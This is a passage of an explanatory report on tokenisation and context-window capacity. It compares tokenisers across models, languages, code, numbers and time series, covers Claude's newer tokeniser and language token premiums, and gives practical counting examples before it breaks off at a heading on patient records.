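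Cutting text into smaller tokens may also improve the model. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) disabled 90 per cent of the vocabulary in Llama 3's tokeniser. The average token shrank from 4.57 to 3.71 bytes, so the same English text needed 23 per cent more tokens. They trained models with both versions, using equal computation for each. With the smallest budget, the full vocabulary was better, at 1.064 bits per byte against 1.082. The difference shrank as the budget grew, and with the largest budget the reduced vocabulary was very slightly better, at 0.847 against 0.848.

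This final lead is negligible, as Limisiewicz and colleagues acknowledge. They rely instead on the trend across budgets, which is statistically clear and suggests that the best token length falls as the budget grows. They explain this by noting that a model performs a round of computation for every token, so shorter tokens mean more computation on the same text. But tokens can be too short, since models that read single characters did much worse at every budget. The largest budget was also tiny compared with what a leading model needs, and the trend may not continue that far.

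Other evidence, however, favours larger vocabularies for larger models. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) covers models that fill in hidden parts of a text instead of writing from left to right. As the models and their training budgets grew, larger vocabularies caught up with a smaller one and even overtook it. An earlier study by Tao and colleagues also concluded that larger models need larger vocabularies. Schaeffer and Koyejo traced the vocabulary size it recommended to a unit error in its code, but they consider the conflict with Limisiewicz and colleagues unexplained.

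They also question bits per byte as a measure, because it favours some tokenisers over others, even for models that have learned nothing, and is a poor guide to how well a model answers questions. Across 85 tokenisers, it correlated most strongly with scores on school mathematics problems, and even there it explained less than a tenth of the variation. Cutting text into smaller tokens may therefore help large models, but no one has shown that it makes their answers more accurate in general. It does reduce how much text fits. A million tokens hold 4.57 million bytes of English at 4.57 bytes per token, but only 3.71 million at 3.71.

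### Models without a fixed vocabulary

The finest practical way to cut text is into single bytes, which the model reads directly. This almost eliminates the two tables and lets the model see the letters of every word. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared byte models with models that had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. On CUTE, a test of tasks such as spelling words and swapping letters, the byte model with a billion parameters scored 99.6 per cent and the token model 76.4 per cent. Byte models also predicted text better than token models of the same size, but worse than token models trained with the same amount of computation. The byte models were trained with two techniques that the token models lacked, so the comparison at equal size somewhat favours them.

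In *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), a byte model needed almost five times as much computation as a token model for the same text. Token models performed better at first, but the byte models overtook them as training continued, despite having fewer parameters (1.28 billion against 1.81 billion). Marathe and colleagues extrapolate that their best byte model would eventually outperform token models by up to 4 per cent on average. That model still relies on an ordinary tokeniser during training, because it reads a marker wherever Llama 3's tokeniser would have cut.

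The main drawback of byte models for long data is that they produce longer sequences. A byte model with a million positions would hold a million English characters, less than a quarter of what Llama 3's tokeniser fits into a million tokens.

Learned chunking is meant to keep the advantages of bytes without the long sequences. In Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), a small model predicts the text one byte at a time, and BLT starts a new chunk where the next byte is hard to predict. For example, the chunk continues after "Constantinop", where the next letter is almost certain, but a new one begins after a full stop, where almost anything may follow. The main model processes whole chunks, and a final stage turns its results back into bytes. *SOMBRERO* (2026) explains that H-Net, another design, learns where to put the boundaries as part of training the whole model.

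A developer can set BLT's average chunk length, and Limisiewicz and colleagues used this to find the best length for each language. It was 3.7 bytes for English but 8.1 for Hindi, which needs about 2.6 times as many bytes for the same content. Text cut into longer chunks takes less compute to process, but a larger model does not necessarily make up for the loss in accuracy. A model with 3.3 billion parameters and four-byte chunks needed about as much compute to run as one with 6.7 billion and eight-byte chunks, but scored higher on a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, at 70.6 per cent against 68.6.

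Developers can also convert a trained token model to work on bytes instead of training a new one. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) reports that earlier conversions remained substantially worse than the originals, and proposes a two-stage method that it applies to Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. Byte models may not need special components to group bytes into chunks. Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary byte model gathers information at certain positions near the ends of words. Without retraining the model, they could make 7 of its 28 layers work on chunks of about four bytes, and it performed nearly as well.

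### Tokens that cross word boundaries

SuperBPE, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes tokens longer by learning ordinary tokens first and then allowing merges across spaces, so a common phrase such as "of the" can become one token. In tests by Limisiewicz and colleagues, it averaged 6.16 bytes per token on English, 35 per cent more than Llama 3's tokeniser. Part of that gain comes from its larger vocabulary, which has 200,000 entries compared with Llama 3's 128,000.

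Models predict text slightly worse with SuperBPE than with ordinary BPE. *The Price of Token Boundaries* (2026) reports a gap of 0.72 per cent in models of about a billion parameters. It is unclear whether the gap grows with scale. In the experiments by Limisiewicz and colleagues, it rose from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent as the training budget increased. With the cross-word method that *The Price of Token Boundaries* proposes, it fell from 18 per cent in a model of 24 million parameters to under 3 per cent in one of 387 million. At SuperBPE's average number of bytes per token, a million-token window would hold about 6.2 million bytes of English instead of 4.6 million.

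## How far token counts differ, and what that does to the limit

Makers state context limits in tokens, but people usually know the length of their data in characters, words or pages. The conversion is a multiplication:

character limit = context limit in tokens × characters per token

The average number of characters per token depends on the tokeniser and the kind of text. Suppose a tokeniser averages four characters per token on a firm's letters and two on its stock lists. A window of a million tokens then holds four million characters of letters but only two million of stock lists. Both figures may be different for another model with the same token limit.

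### Ten tokenisers and eight kinds of text

Roberts and colleagues measured characters per token for ten tokenisers, including those of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5, Grok 4, Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3. They used eight kinds of text: essays, scientific papers, Python code, web pages, tables from financial reports, random identifiers, the digits of π, and emojis. They averaged the results over 50 samples of each kind, each at least 1,000 characters long.

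For six of the eight kinds of text, the highest and lowest averages differed by roughly 20 to 50 per cent. For digits and emojis they differed by 100 per cent, so one model could fit twice as many digits as another into the same number of tokens.

The kind of text made an even bigger difference than the tokeniser. With most tokenisers, essays and code had nearly ten times as many characters per token as emojis. Essays also had about 25 per cent more characters per token than scientific papers, although both are English prose. If a researcher works out a character limit from essays and then loads papers, only about four-fifths of the expected amount will fit.

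Errors in a text also raise its token count. When Roberts and colleagues replaced randomly chosen characters in an essay with others, the number of characters per token fell exponentially as the errors increased. Tokenisers split misspelt words into smaller pieces, so a badly scanned archive may take up far more of a context window than a clean copy of the same length.

To compare models in a single unit, Roberts and colleagues converted each context limit into characters, then into the number of Llama 3 tokens needed for an essay of that length. For example, if a model with a million-token limit averages two characters per token on tables, it can hold two million characters of them. If Llama 3's tokeniser averages 4.5 characters per token on essays, an essay of two million characters takes only about 444,000 tokens. By this measure, context limits were far below the advertised figures on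 almost every kind of text. Part of that shortfall arises because the unit is based on essays, which have some of the highest averages of characters per token. Basing the unit on another kind of text would not change how the models rank on a given kind of text.

### Does a token equal three-quarters of a word?

Epoch AI's conversions rely on a common rule of thumb, 0.75 English words per token. Roberts and colleagues conclude that this rule is too simple. They tested it on the 10,000 most frequent English words. Claude and Gemini averaged well above 0.75 words per token for the first 5,000 and only approached 0.75 near the end of the list. For DeepSeek and Mistral, the average over the whole list was closer to 0.6. For 10,000 words drawn at random from a large dictionary, the averages were between 0.35 and 0.45.

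Their word list is a harder test of the rule than ordinary prose, because it counts each word once, while running text often repeats words such as "the", "and" and "of", each of which is usually one token. *The African Language Tax* (2026) counted tokens in translated sentences in 21 languages with 11 tokenisers. Its English sentences needed 1.22 to 1.26 tokens per word, or 0.79 to 0.82 words per token, so the rule slightly underestimates how much general English prose fits with those 11 tokenisers.

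The rule of 0.75 words per token fails for specialised vocabulary. It also fails for current Claude models, which neither study covers. Anthropic equates a million tokens on these models with roughly 555,000 words. On its earlier models, a million tokens held about 750,000 words, as the rule predicts.

### The new tokeniser in Claude Opus 4.7

The difference began with Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a new tokeniser. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the tokeniser "improves how the model processes text" and that the same input could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. The price per token stayed the same.

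Some users soon measured increases above that range. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted the instructions that Anthropic gives Opus 4.7 in its own applications. They came to 5,039 tokens with the old tokeniser and 7,335 with the new one, 1.46 times as many. A 30-page PDF, mostly text, came to 56,482 tokens with the old tokeniser and 60,934 with the new one, only 1.08 times as many. Two counts are too few to establish an average, but they show how much the increase varies with the input.

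A much larger sample comes from OpenRouter, a service that forwards users' requests to many companies' models. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville examined over a million requests from customers who had mainly used Opus 4.6 and then switched to 4.7. The texts before and after the switch were different, so comparing token counts directly would have been misleading. OpenRouter therefore also measures every request in fixed units, counting each group of four ordinary keyboard characters as one unit and every other character, such as an emoji, as one unit. Summerville divided Anthropic's token count by this measure for both models and compared the ratios.

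The ratio rose by 42 to 45 per cent for prompts of up to 10,000 units and by 32 to 34 per cent for longer ones. Most of these customers were programming, and some of the increase may be due to a change in what they sent. Even so, the result suggests that users should plan for an increase near the top of Anthropic's range, and a larger one for some material.

Playcode, a small company that sells an AI website builder, compared the two tokenisers on identical files. The table gives the counts it published in *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, with characters per token calculated from them.

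| Sample | Characters | Tokens, old | Tokens, new | Increase | Characters per token, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English prose | 2,115 | 476 | 636 | 34% | 3.33 |
| Web page (HTML) | 3,195 | 1,131 | 1,302 | 15% | 2.45 |
| JavaScript | 1,933 | 659 | 794 | 20% | 2.43 |
| Python | 2,251 | 831 | 1,022 | 23% | 2.20 |
| TypeScript | 2,888 | 898 | 1,178 | 31% | 2.45 |
| Rust | 2,924 | 1,019 | 1,312 | 29% | 2.23 |
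| Tool description (JSON) | 9,948 | 2,631 | 3,306 | 26% | 3.01 |
| Instructions for an agent | 42,661 | 10,761 | 14,953 | 39% | 2.85 |

The agent's instructions, like those Willison counted, needed over 35 per cent more tokens. stas-in-ops' *opus 4.7* (2026), a post on a personal blog, covers 53 languages and 12 types of data. English prose needed 31 per cent more tokens, source code 22 per cent more, and programmers' compound names such as "getUserByEmail" 51 per cent more. The counts did not change for Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, digits or JSON, a format for structured data. Playcode's JSON file did need more tokens, perhaps because its tool descriptions contain a lot of English.

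The blog's explanation is that Anthropic removed long English entries from the vocabulary. That would fit the pattern, but Anthropic has not published the tokeniser, so outsiders cannot check this explanation. Nor has it explained how the change improves processing. Shorter tokens may help by adding computation, as in the experiments by Limisiewicz and colleagues.

### Which Claude models use it

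Every Claude model since Opus 4.7 uses the new tokeniser. Anthropic's *Token counting* lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the three Mythos models with the same numbers. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* says the tokeniser is used by "Claude 4.7 and later models", which includes the later Opus models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says Sonnet 5.5 shares the tokeniser of Sonnet 5. All three pages put the increase in token counts over older models at about 30 per cent. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 still use the old tokeniser.

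A customer who moves from an older million-token Claude model to a newer one therefore keeps the same stated limit but can fit less text. By Anthropic's word counts, capacity falls 26 per cent, from 750,000 words to 555,000. A larger limit can more than offset this. Haiku 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million for Haiku 5.5. The newer window has five times as many tokens but holds only about 3.8 times as much text, because the same text takes 30 per cent more tokens.

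### What a million tokens hold of program code

Playcode counted the same TypeScript file of 2,888 characters with several companies' tokenisers. TypeScript is a programming language common in web applications.

| Tokeniser | Tokens | Characters per token | Characters in a million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 models | 681 | 4.24 | 4.2 million |
| Grok 4.5 | 718 | 4.02 | 4.0 million |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 788 | 3.66 | 3.7 million |
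| Claude before Opus 4.7 | 898 | 3.22 | 3.2 million |
| Claude from Opus 4.7 on | 1,178 | 2.45 | 2.5 million |

For code like this, a million GPT tokens hold 73 per cent more than a million tokens of a current Claude model. The counting method is sound, because Playcode used the companies' own counters for Claude, Gemini and Grok, and checked OpenAI's published tokeniser against the counts that OpenAI returned for real requests to three GPT-5 models. But the test used one short file, chosen by a company that builds its product with TypeScript, so the result may not apply to other code.

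Summerville's figures provide a rough check. OpenRouter's unit is four ordinary characters, so Opus 4.7's ratios of 1.41 to 1.73 tokens per unit are about 2.3 to 2.8 characters per token. The longest prompts had the lowest figure. The requests were mostly programming and came from many customers, so about 2.5 characters per token seems a reasonable estimate for code on current Claude models.

Other recent tokenisers probably differ much less on code. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) compares tokenisers on eight programming languages and reports nearly identical bytes per token for Llama 3.1, China's Kimi K2 and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, though the three differ widely on human languages. It attributes the similarity on code to makers training their tokenisers on much the same public code, and to the small set of characters that code uses. GPT-2's tokeniser, which OpenAI built before makers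 included much code in training, lagged by 29 to 51 per cent. The large gap in the TypeScript example therefore comes mostly from Claude's new tokeniser.

The same gap appears in English prose. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, gives 3.1 characters per token for Claude 4.7 and 4.8 and about 4.2 to 4.8 for other model families. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) ran 1,997 sentences of English news through seven tokenisers. The current Claude tokeniser produced 84,000 tokens, and the other six produced 52,000 to 54,000. Current Claude models therefore need about 35 to 60 per cent more tokens for English than other models, depending on the study and the model compared.

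These figures also suggest that Anthropic's conversion is conservative for prose. The company equates a million tokens with 2.5 million characters, close to the TypeScript result. A million tokens would hold 3.1 million characters of English at M-GATE's rate and 3.3 million at the rate of Playcode's prose sample.

### Languages other than English

Characters per token is a poor measure for comparing languages. *Tokka-Bench* gives 0.67 tokens per character for Chinese with Kimi K2's tokeniser, so a million tokens would hold about 1.5 million Chinese characters. That is far fewer characters than in English, but each one carries much more meaning than a letter. Researchers therefore count tokens in translations of the same text and calculate a premium, which is the token count in one language divided by the count in English with the same tokeniser. A window holds 1 divided by the premium as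 much content as it would in English, so a premium of 2 halves the content that fits.

Silfverström sent about 3,000 sentences in English and four Nordic languages to twelve models in November 2026. On encyclopaedic text, the leading models of nine companies needed 32 to 68 per cent more tokens for Swedish than for English, 38 to 73 per cent more for Danish, and 56 to 100 per cent more for Finnish. Kimi K3.1 Pro needed the most extra tokens for Swedish, so its context window holds about 60 per cent as much content in Swedish as in English. The increases over English were slightly smaller for news text.

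The Swedish sentences were almost exactly as long as the English ones in characters, so their whole premium came from the tokenisers. In other languages, the translation may also be longer. Serval separates the two effects for French. The French news text had 18 per cent more characters than the English, and OpenAI's tokeniser used 15 per cent more tokens per character, which together give a premium of 1.36 (1.18 × 1.15). The full premium is useful for deciding whether to work in French or English. To check whether a French file of known length fits, only the 15 per cent is needed, because the file's length already includes the extra characters.

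The next table shows premiums from Serval's news text for five languages. The OpenAI row covers GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models.

| Tokeniser | French | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 1.66 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
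| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| Mistral | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.84 | 14.32 |

Tokenisers differ much more for Hindi and Khmer than for French. A window holds about 41 per cent as much Khmer as English with Gemma's tokeniser, but only 7 per cent with Mistral's. Chinese needs slightly fewer tokens than English with DeepSeek's tokeniser, so a different script does not by itself cause a high premium. Serval counted tokens in 124 translations with the six tokenisers in the table, and the median premium ranged from 1.69 to 2.15 depending on the tokeniser.

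India's many scripts allow a closer comparison. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 translated sentences, using nine tokenisers and 25 combinations of language and script. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, Hindi needed 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Bengali 1.72 times, Odia 5.01 times, and Santali in its own Ol Chiki script 13.72 times. At that last ratio, a million-token window holds as much Santali as a window of about 73,000 tokens holds English.

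Newer tokenisers have greatly reduced the premium for some of these languages. The Hindi premium fell from 4.78 with GPT-4's tokeniser to 1.57 with GPT-4o's, though the Santali premium rose slightly from 12.76. Tokenisers designed for Indian languages can do better. The tokeniser used in two models from the Indian company Sarvam had premiums between 1.21 and 2.50 on all 25 combinations. But a specialised tokeniser can still do badly on some languages. An earlier Sarvam tokeniser had a premium of only 1.14 for Hindi but 7.41 for Urdu, a closely related language that uses Arabic script.

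Writing an Indian language in Latin letters used to save many tokens. With GPT-4's tokeniser, text that people had transcribed into Latin letters needed only 25 to 53 per cent as many tokens as the original. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the two versions needed about the same number in most languages, and with Sarvam's newer one the Latin version usually needed more. Latin script does not guarantee a low count. Mizo, which uses it, had a premium of 1.81 with GPT-4o's tokeniser, higher than Hindi's. In *The African Language Tax*, Yoruba, which also uses Latin letters, needed between 1.7 and 3.1 tokens per word, depending on the tokeniser.

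Premiums matter more as a conversation grows. Serval simulated an agent with a 128,000-token window whose transcript grows each turn by the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens of text. The window was full at turn 26 in English and at turn 19 in French, where the premium was 1.41.

All these figures depend on the text. *Inherited Weights* (2026) compares two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 with the same tokeniser. Changing the kind of text can have a larger effect. *How much more you pay for non-English prompts* (Sobol, 2026) counts tokens in 14 European languages on Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Greek had a premium of 3.09 for a technical prompt and 2.16 for the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, while the Portuguese premiums for the same texts were 1.62 and 1.15. The texts were only about 500 English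 tokens long and Sobol used machine translation, so the exact values are not reliable. But the differences are large enough to show that a premium measured on news may not apply to manuals.

### When a low premium misleads

Claude's window almost certainly holds much less Swedish than a GPT window of the same size, even though Claude's premium for Swedish is slightly lower. Of the nine leading models that Silfverström compared on Swedish, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest premium, at 1.32, while GPT-6.1 had 1.35.

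A premium is a ratio to the English token count, so it can be low because that count is high. Opus 5.5 uses the new tokeniser, which produced about 1.6 times as many tokens as OpenAI's on Serval's English news. Suppose that ratio also holds for Silfverström's sentences and GPT-6.1 uses the same tokeniser as the GPT-5 models. For each token GPT-6.1 uses on the English sentences, Opus 5.5 would then use about 2.1 on the Swedish versions (1.6 × 1.32) and GPT-6.1 would use 1.35. Opus 5.5 would therefore need over 50 per cent more tokens for the same Swedish text.

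Serval's token counts for 1,000 sentences in English and French show the same effect without those assumptions. The last column divides each French count by OpenAI's English count. Arimbur and colleagues recommend this correction because it gives every tokeniser the same baseline.

| Tokeniser | English tokens | French tokens | Premium | French tokens per OpenAI English token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
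| Mistral | 23,868 | 29,707 | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| OpenAI | 22,999 | 29,826 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Gemma 3 | 23,389 | 30,900 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Claude, new tokeniser | 36,578 | 52,059 | 1.42 | 2.26 |
| DeepSeek | 23,148 | 33,695 | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3 | 23,750 | 35,371 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Llama 3 | 23,219 | 35,162 | 1.51 | 1.53 |

Claude needs 48 per cent more tokens than Llama 3 for the French text, even though its premium is lower. The other tokenisers have nearly equal English counts, so ranking them by premium or by the corrected figure gives almost the same order.

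A language's token premium over English can fall just because English text needs more tokens. According to stas-in-ops, the change in Opus 4.7 raised the token count of English text by 31 per cent and left that of Hindi text the same. A premium of 2 would therefore have fallen to about 1.5, although a million tokens held as much Hindi as before.

Serval produced the effect deliberately by training tokenisers on different mixtures of English and French. Raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the premium from about 1.8 to 1.17 by reducing the number of tokens French needed. Between a quarter and three-quarters, French counts fell by only another 2.3 per cent, while English counts rose by 3.8 per cent. At the highest French share, the premium fell to about 0.75, mainly because English needed more tokens.

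A low token count can also mean that the tokeniser has lost some of the text. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a premium of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, with the tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3. With multilingual BERT's tokeniser, Shan needs less than half as many tokens as English, probably because that tokeniser replaces words it cannot represent with "unknown" tokens. *Inherited Weights* describes the same problem in Tucano, a Brazilian model whose tokeniser replaced up to half of the text in some scripts, and leaves out the affected premiums.

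### How to count

A token count from one company's tokeniser is a poor guide to the count from another's. A developer who used OpenAI's tokeniser to budget for a current Claude model would have expected 681 tokens from the TypeScript file instead of 1,178, an underestimate of 42 per cent. OpenAI publishes its tokeniser as a free software library, while Anthropic, Google and xAI, the maker of Grok, offer counting services. Anthropic's service is free and uses the tokeniser of the model named in the request. Anthropic advises customers who are changing models to count the same request under both.

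The count should cover the whole request, not just the document. In Anthropic's examples, a greeting with a one-line system prompt comes to 14 tokens, while a one-line question about the weather comes to 403 because the request also describes a tool. Anthropic's counter doesn't accept most of the tools that run on the company's servers, such as web search, so a developer using those has to send a real request and read the token count in the response. Serval notes that Anthropic describes the counts as estimates, so planning to fill the window to the last token is risky.

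Counting the tokens in the whole document is best when the document already exists and will not change. For data that keeps arriving, a sample gives an average number of characters per token. The sample should come from different parts of the real data, so that it includes the same language, tables, identifiers and scanning errors. If the collection mixes very different kinds of material, a separate average for each kind shows how the token count changes with the mixture.

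Finally, the answer needs room in the window. With Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a developer's cap on output also covers the model's reasoning. The new tokeniser affects output too, so Anthropic warns that a cap that suited Haiku 4.5 may cut off an equivalent answer from Haiku 5.5. Reasoning from earlier turns also stays in Haiku 5.5's window, whereas Haiku 4.5 kept only the latest reasoning.

Suppose the company with the archive of three million characters of English prose now wants to load it into the million-token window of Claude Fable 5.2. At the usual four characters per token, the archive takes 750,000 tokens and fits easily. At M-GATE's 3.1, it takes about 968,000 and barely fits. At Anthropic's 2.5, it takes 1.2 million and does not fit. To get a better estimate, the company counts the tokens in 50 passages from across the archive. The passages total 200,000 characters and 64,000 tokens,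 or 3.125 characters per token. At that ratio, the whole archive should take 960,000 tokens.

If the instructions take 10,000 tokens and the company reserves 60,000 for reasoning and the answer, 930,000 remain for the archive. The character limit is then 930,000 × 3.125, or about 2.91 million, so the company must leave out about 94,000 characters. If it needs only a short answer and reserves 20,000 tokens, the limit rises to about 3.03 million characters and the whole archive fits, with room for about 31,000 more.

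## Numbers, logs, genomes and video: long data that is not prose

The company could estimate the size of its archive from characters per token, but that ratio is of little use for a heart trace or a video. Such data is easier to measure in tokens per reading, medical event, DNA base or second. Some long series are too big for the context window. Others would fit if their format wasted fewer tokens, and some fit easily but the model uses them poorly.

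### How tokenisers split numbers

Some tokenisers split numbers into single digits and others into groups of up to three. Older ones often split them into whatever pieces their merges produced. The table shows how each method splits 42235630.

| Method | Pieces | Tokens |
|---|---|---:|
| Single digits | 4, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 3, 0 | 8 |
| Groups of three, from the left | 422, 356, 30 | 3 |
| Learned merges (GPT-3) | 422, 35, 630 | 3 |

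In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show how GPT-3's tokeniser splits a number and warn that changing one digit can produce entirely different tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen split numbers into single digits. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open-weight models have a token for every number of one to three digits.

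How a tokeniser splits numbers makes a large difference to how many tokens tables and sensor readings take up. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the number 100 is one token in Llama 3, three in Gemma and Qwen, and four in Mistral and Phi, which add a token for a leading space.

Grouping digits in threes saves tokens but can make arithmetic harder. A tokeniser that groups from the left cuts 1234 into 123 and 4, and 12345 into 123 and 45, so the token 123 stands for 1,230 in one number and 12,300 in the other. Grouping from the right gives 1 and 234, then 12 and 345, so the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* summarises a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse, which found that grouping from the right or using single digits improved accuracy.

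How a model writes numbers may matter more than how it reads them. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers. Models that read and wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably, and the best of them made no mistakes. The best models that used one token for each whole number got only 85.3 per cent of the sums right. The researchers then trained models that read numbers one way and wrote them the other. Their training resembled that of models that used the same output method for both reading and writing, probably because a model that writes 578 as one token must work out all three digits at once.

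The final scores support this less clearly. The best models that read whole numbers and wrote digits scored 98.6 per cent, while the best that read digits and wrote whole numbers scored 98.9 per cent. All the models handled numbers with the last digit first, which makes addition easier. Baeumel and colleagues also surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10 per cent reported how the models they tested split numbers. Published comparisons of models' arithmetic may therefore partly reflect differences in their tokenisers.

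*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) proposes representing a number of any length as a single token. This would shorten numerical data considerably, but so far there are results only for small models.

### Sensor readings written as text

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time. Gruver and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-3 and Llama 2 could forecast one written as plain text. Their method, LLMTime, works as follows:

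1. Rescale the readings so that large values do not waste digits.
2. Round to a fixed number of decimal places and drop the decimal point.
3. Put a comma between readings and, for GPT-3, a space between digits so that each becomes its own token.
4. Let the model continue the text, perhaps 20 times, and take the median at each time step as the forecast.

With two decimal places and no rescaling, the readings 0.123, 1.23, 12.3 and 123.0 become "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0 , 1 2 3 0 0", which is 17 tokens if each digit and comma takes one. The spaces helped GPT-3 but hurt Llama 2, whose tokeniser already split numbers into digits, so the spaces only added tokens.

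LLMTime had the lowest or second-lowest average error on each of three collections of series, without being trained on them. But some series were too long for the context windows of the time, so keeping more digits left less room for history. At four tokens per reading (three digits and a comma), Llama 2's window of about 4,000 tokens would have held about 1,000 readings.

If every reading is a whole number below 1,000 and the tokeniser has a token for each of those numbers, a reading takes two tokens, one for the number and one for the separator. If the tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, a three-digit reading and its separator take four tokens.

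| Series | Readings | Tokens at two per reading | Tokens at four per reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One reading a second for a day | 86,400 | 172,800 | 345,600 |
| Heart trace, 250 readings a second for an hour | 900,000 | 1,800,000 | 3,600,000 |

A day of readings taken once a second fits easily in a million-token window, even if the tokeniser splits numbers into single digits. At two tokens per reading, the heart trace would fill the same window after 33 minutes, and a 24-hour recording would need 43 million tokens.

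Careless formatting can make even the slower series too long. If each reading starts with a full date and time, such as "2026-06-01 00:00:01", a tokeniser that groups digits in threes would need about 12 more tokens per reading, bringing the day's total to 1.2 million tokens. Stating the start time and the interval once gives the same information if no readings are missing.

Decimals also use many tokens. *Univariate to Multivariate* (2025) reports that Llama splits "3.75" into four tokens. In *TOKON* (2025), the three readings "1023.37, 950.2, 1111.11," take 12 tokens. Rescaling readings to whole numbers that are already in the vocabulary typically shortens a series by a factor of two to three.

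Averaging shortens a series further, but whether it is safe depends on the data. Minute averages of a room's temperature reduce a day to 1,440 readings and probably lose nothing of interest, so a better format solves the problem. In a heart trace, the sharp spike of each beat lasts about a tenth of a second, or 25 readings at 250 a second. Averaging every ten readings would cut the hour to 180,000 tokens but leave only two or three points per spike, which could hide the abnormality a doctor is looking for. The context window is therefore a real constraint for heart traces.

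### Patches instead of digits

Models built for time series don't represent readings as digits. According to *Timestral* (2026), most of them divide the series into patches, or blocks of consecutive readings. The model converts each patch directly into one vector, which takes the place of a token. Patches of 32 readings would reduce the hour-long heart trace to 28,125 tokens, a 64th of what it needs as text.

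Larger patches reduce computation but may lose detail. *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (Yehya, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) tested patches of 4 to 256 readings on 97 forecasting tasks. It compared models that process the whole input at once with models that predict each patch from the ones before it.

Smaller patches were consistently better for models that process the whole input at once. With 2,048 readings of history, patches of eight readings gave the lowest error on 57 of the 97 tasks, against 22 for patches of 16. But moving from 16 to eight doubled the computation needed for training and reduced error only modestly. Models that predict one patch at a time did best overall with patches of 64, though patches of 128 were better for medium and long forecasts. Every model had the same number of training steps, so those with smaller patches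 used more computation, which may explain part of their advantage.

Increasing the history from 1,024 to 2,048 readings also reduced errors substantially, but going from 2,048 to 4,096 helped less. Yehya and colleagues suggest that their training method had reached its limit, so older readings may still be useful.

None of these models used more than 4,096 past readings, which is about 16 seconds of the heart trace. Patches can make an hour of readings short enough to process, but a model trained on seconds of data may not handle an hour well. Most time-series models also cannot take a doctor's note alongside the readings. *Chronicle* (2026) presents a model trained on both language and time series, an approach that may eventually remove the need to choose between a language model and a time-series model.

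### Identifiers and disguised code

Computer logs are full of random-looking strings, which tokenisers break into many small tokens. A common example is the UUID, a string of 32 hexadecimal digits that identifies a user, a file or a transaction. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2024), in *Needle Threading*, found that a pair of UUIDs took about 50 tokens in GPT-4o and 75 in Gemini 1.5. For these strings, Gemini 1.5 Flash's limit of a million tokens was equivalent to about 700,000 GPT-4o tokens.

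A UUID takes about 25 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, so 40,000 log lines with one UUID each would use a million tokens on the identifiers alone. If the lines concern only a few hundred users, a program can replace each UUID with a short label such as "user 17" and keep a list of the originals elsewhere. The labels still show which lines concern the same user, and they take perhaps a tenth as many tokens.

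Disguised program code can be just as wasteful of tokens. In an example from Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, a program that only prints "Hello World!" grows from six tokens to 790 after an off-the-shelf tool scrambles it. Their program, CASHEWS, undoes much of this before a malware scanner passes the file to a language model. It first decodes hidden text, repeating this step because one layer may conceal another. Next it separates modules bundled into one file and picks out the code that could affect risky operations, such as sending data elsewhere. Finally, it abbreviates long names and lists.

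With CASHEWS, the scanners that had skipped many of the 512 large files analysed 98.8 to 100 per cent of them. The share of harmful files they missed fell by up to 18.6 percentage points. Preparing a file took a median of 30 seconds, but the total cost of analysis fell by 34.6 per cent because the models had less to process.

Decoding data can be better than using a larger window. The compromised package contained a list of 1,338,787 numbers, which would take at least 2.7 million tokens with a separator after each number. If each number stands for one character, the decoded program has about 1.3 million characters, or roughly 450,000 tokens at three characters per token. It would fit in a million-token window, and the model could process code rather than numbers.

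### Patient records

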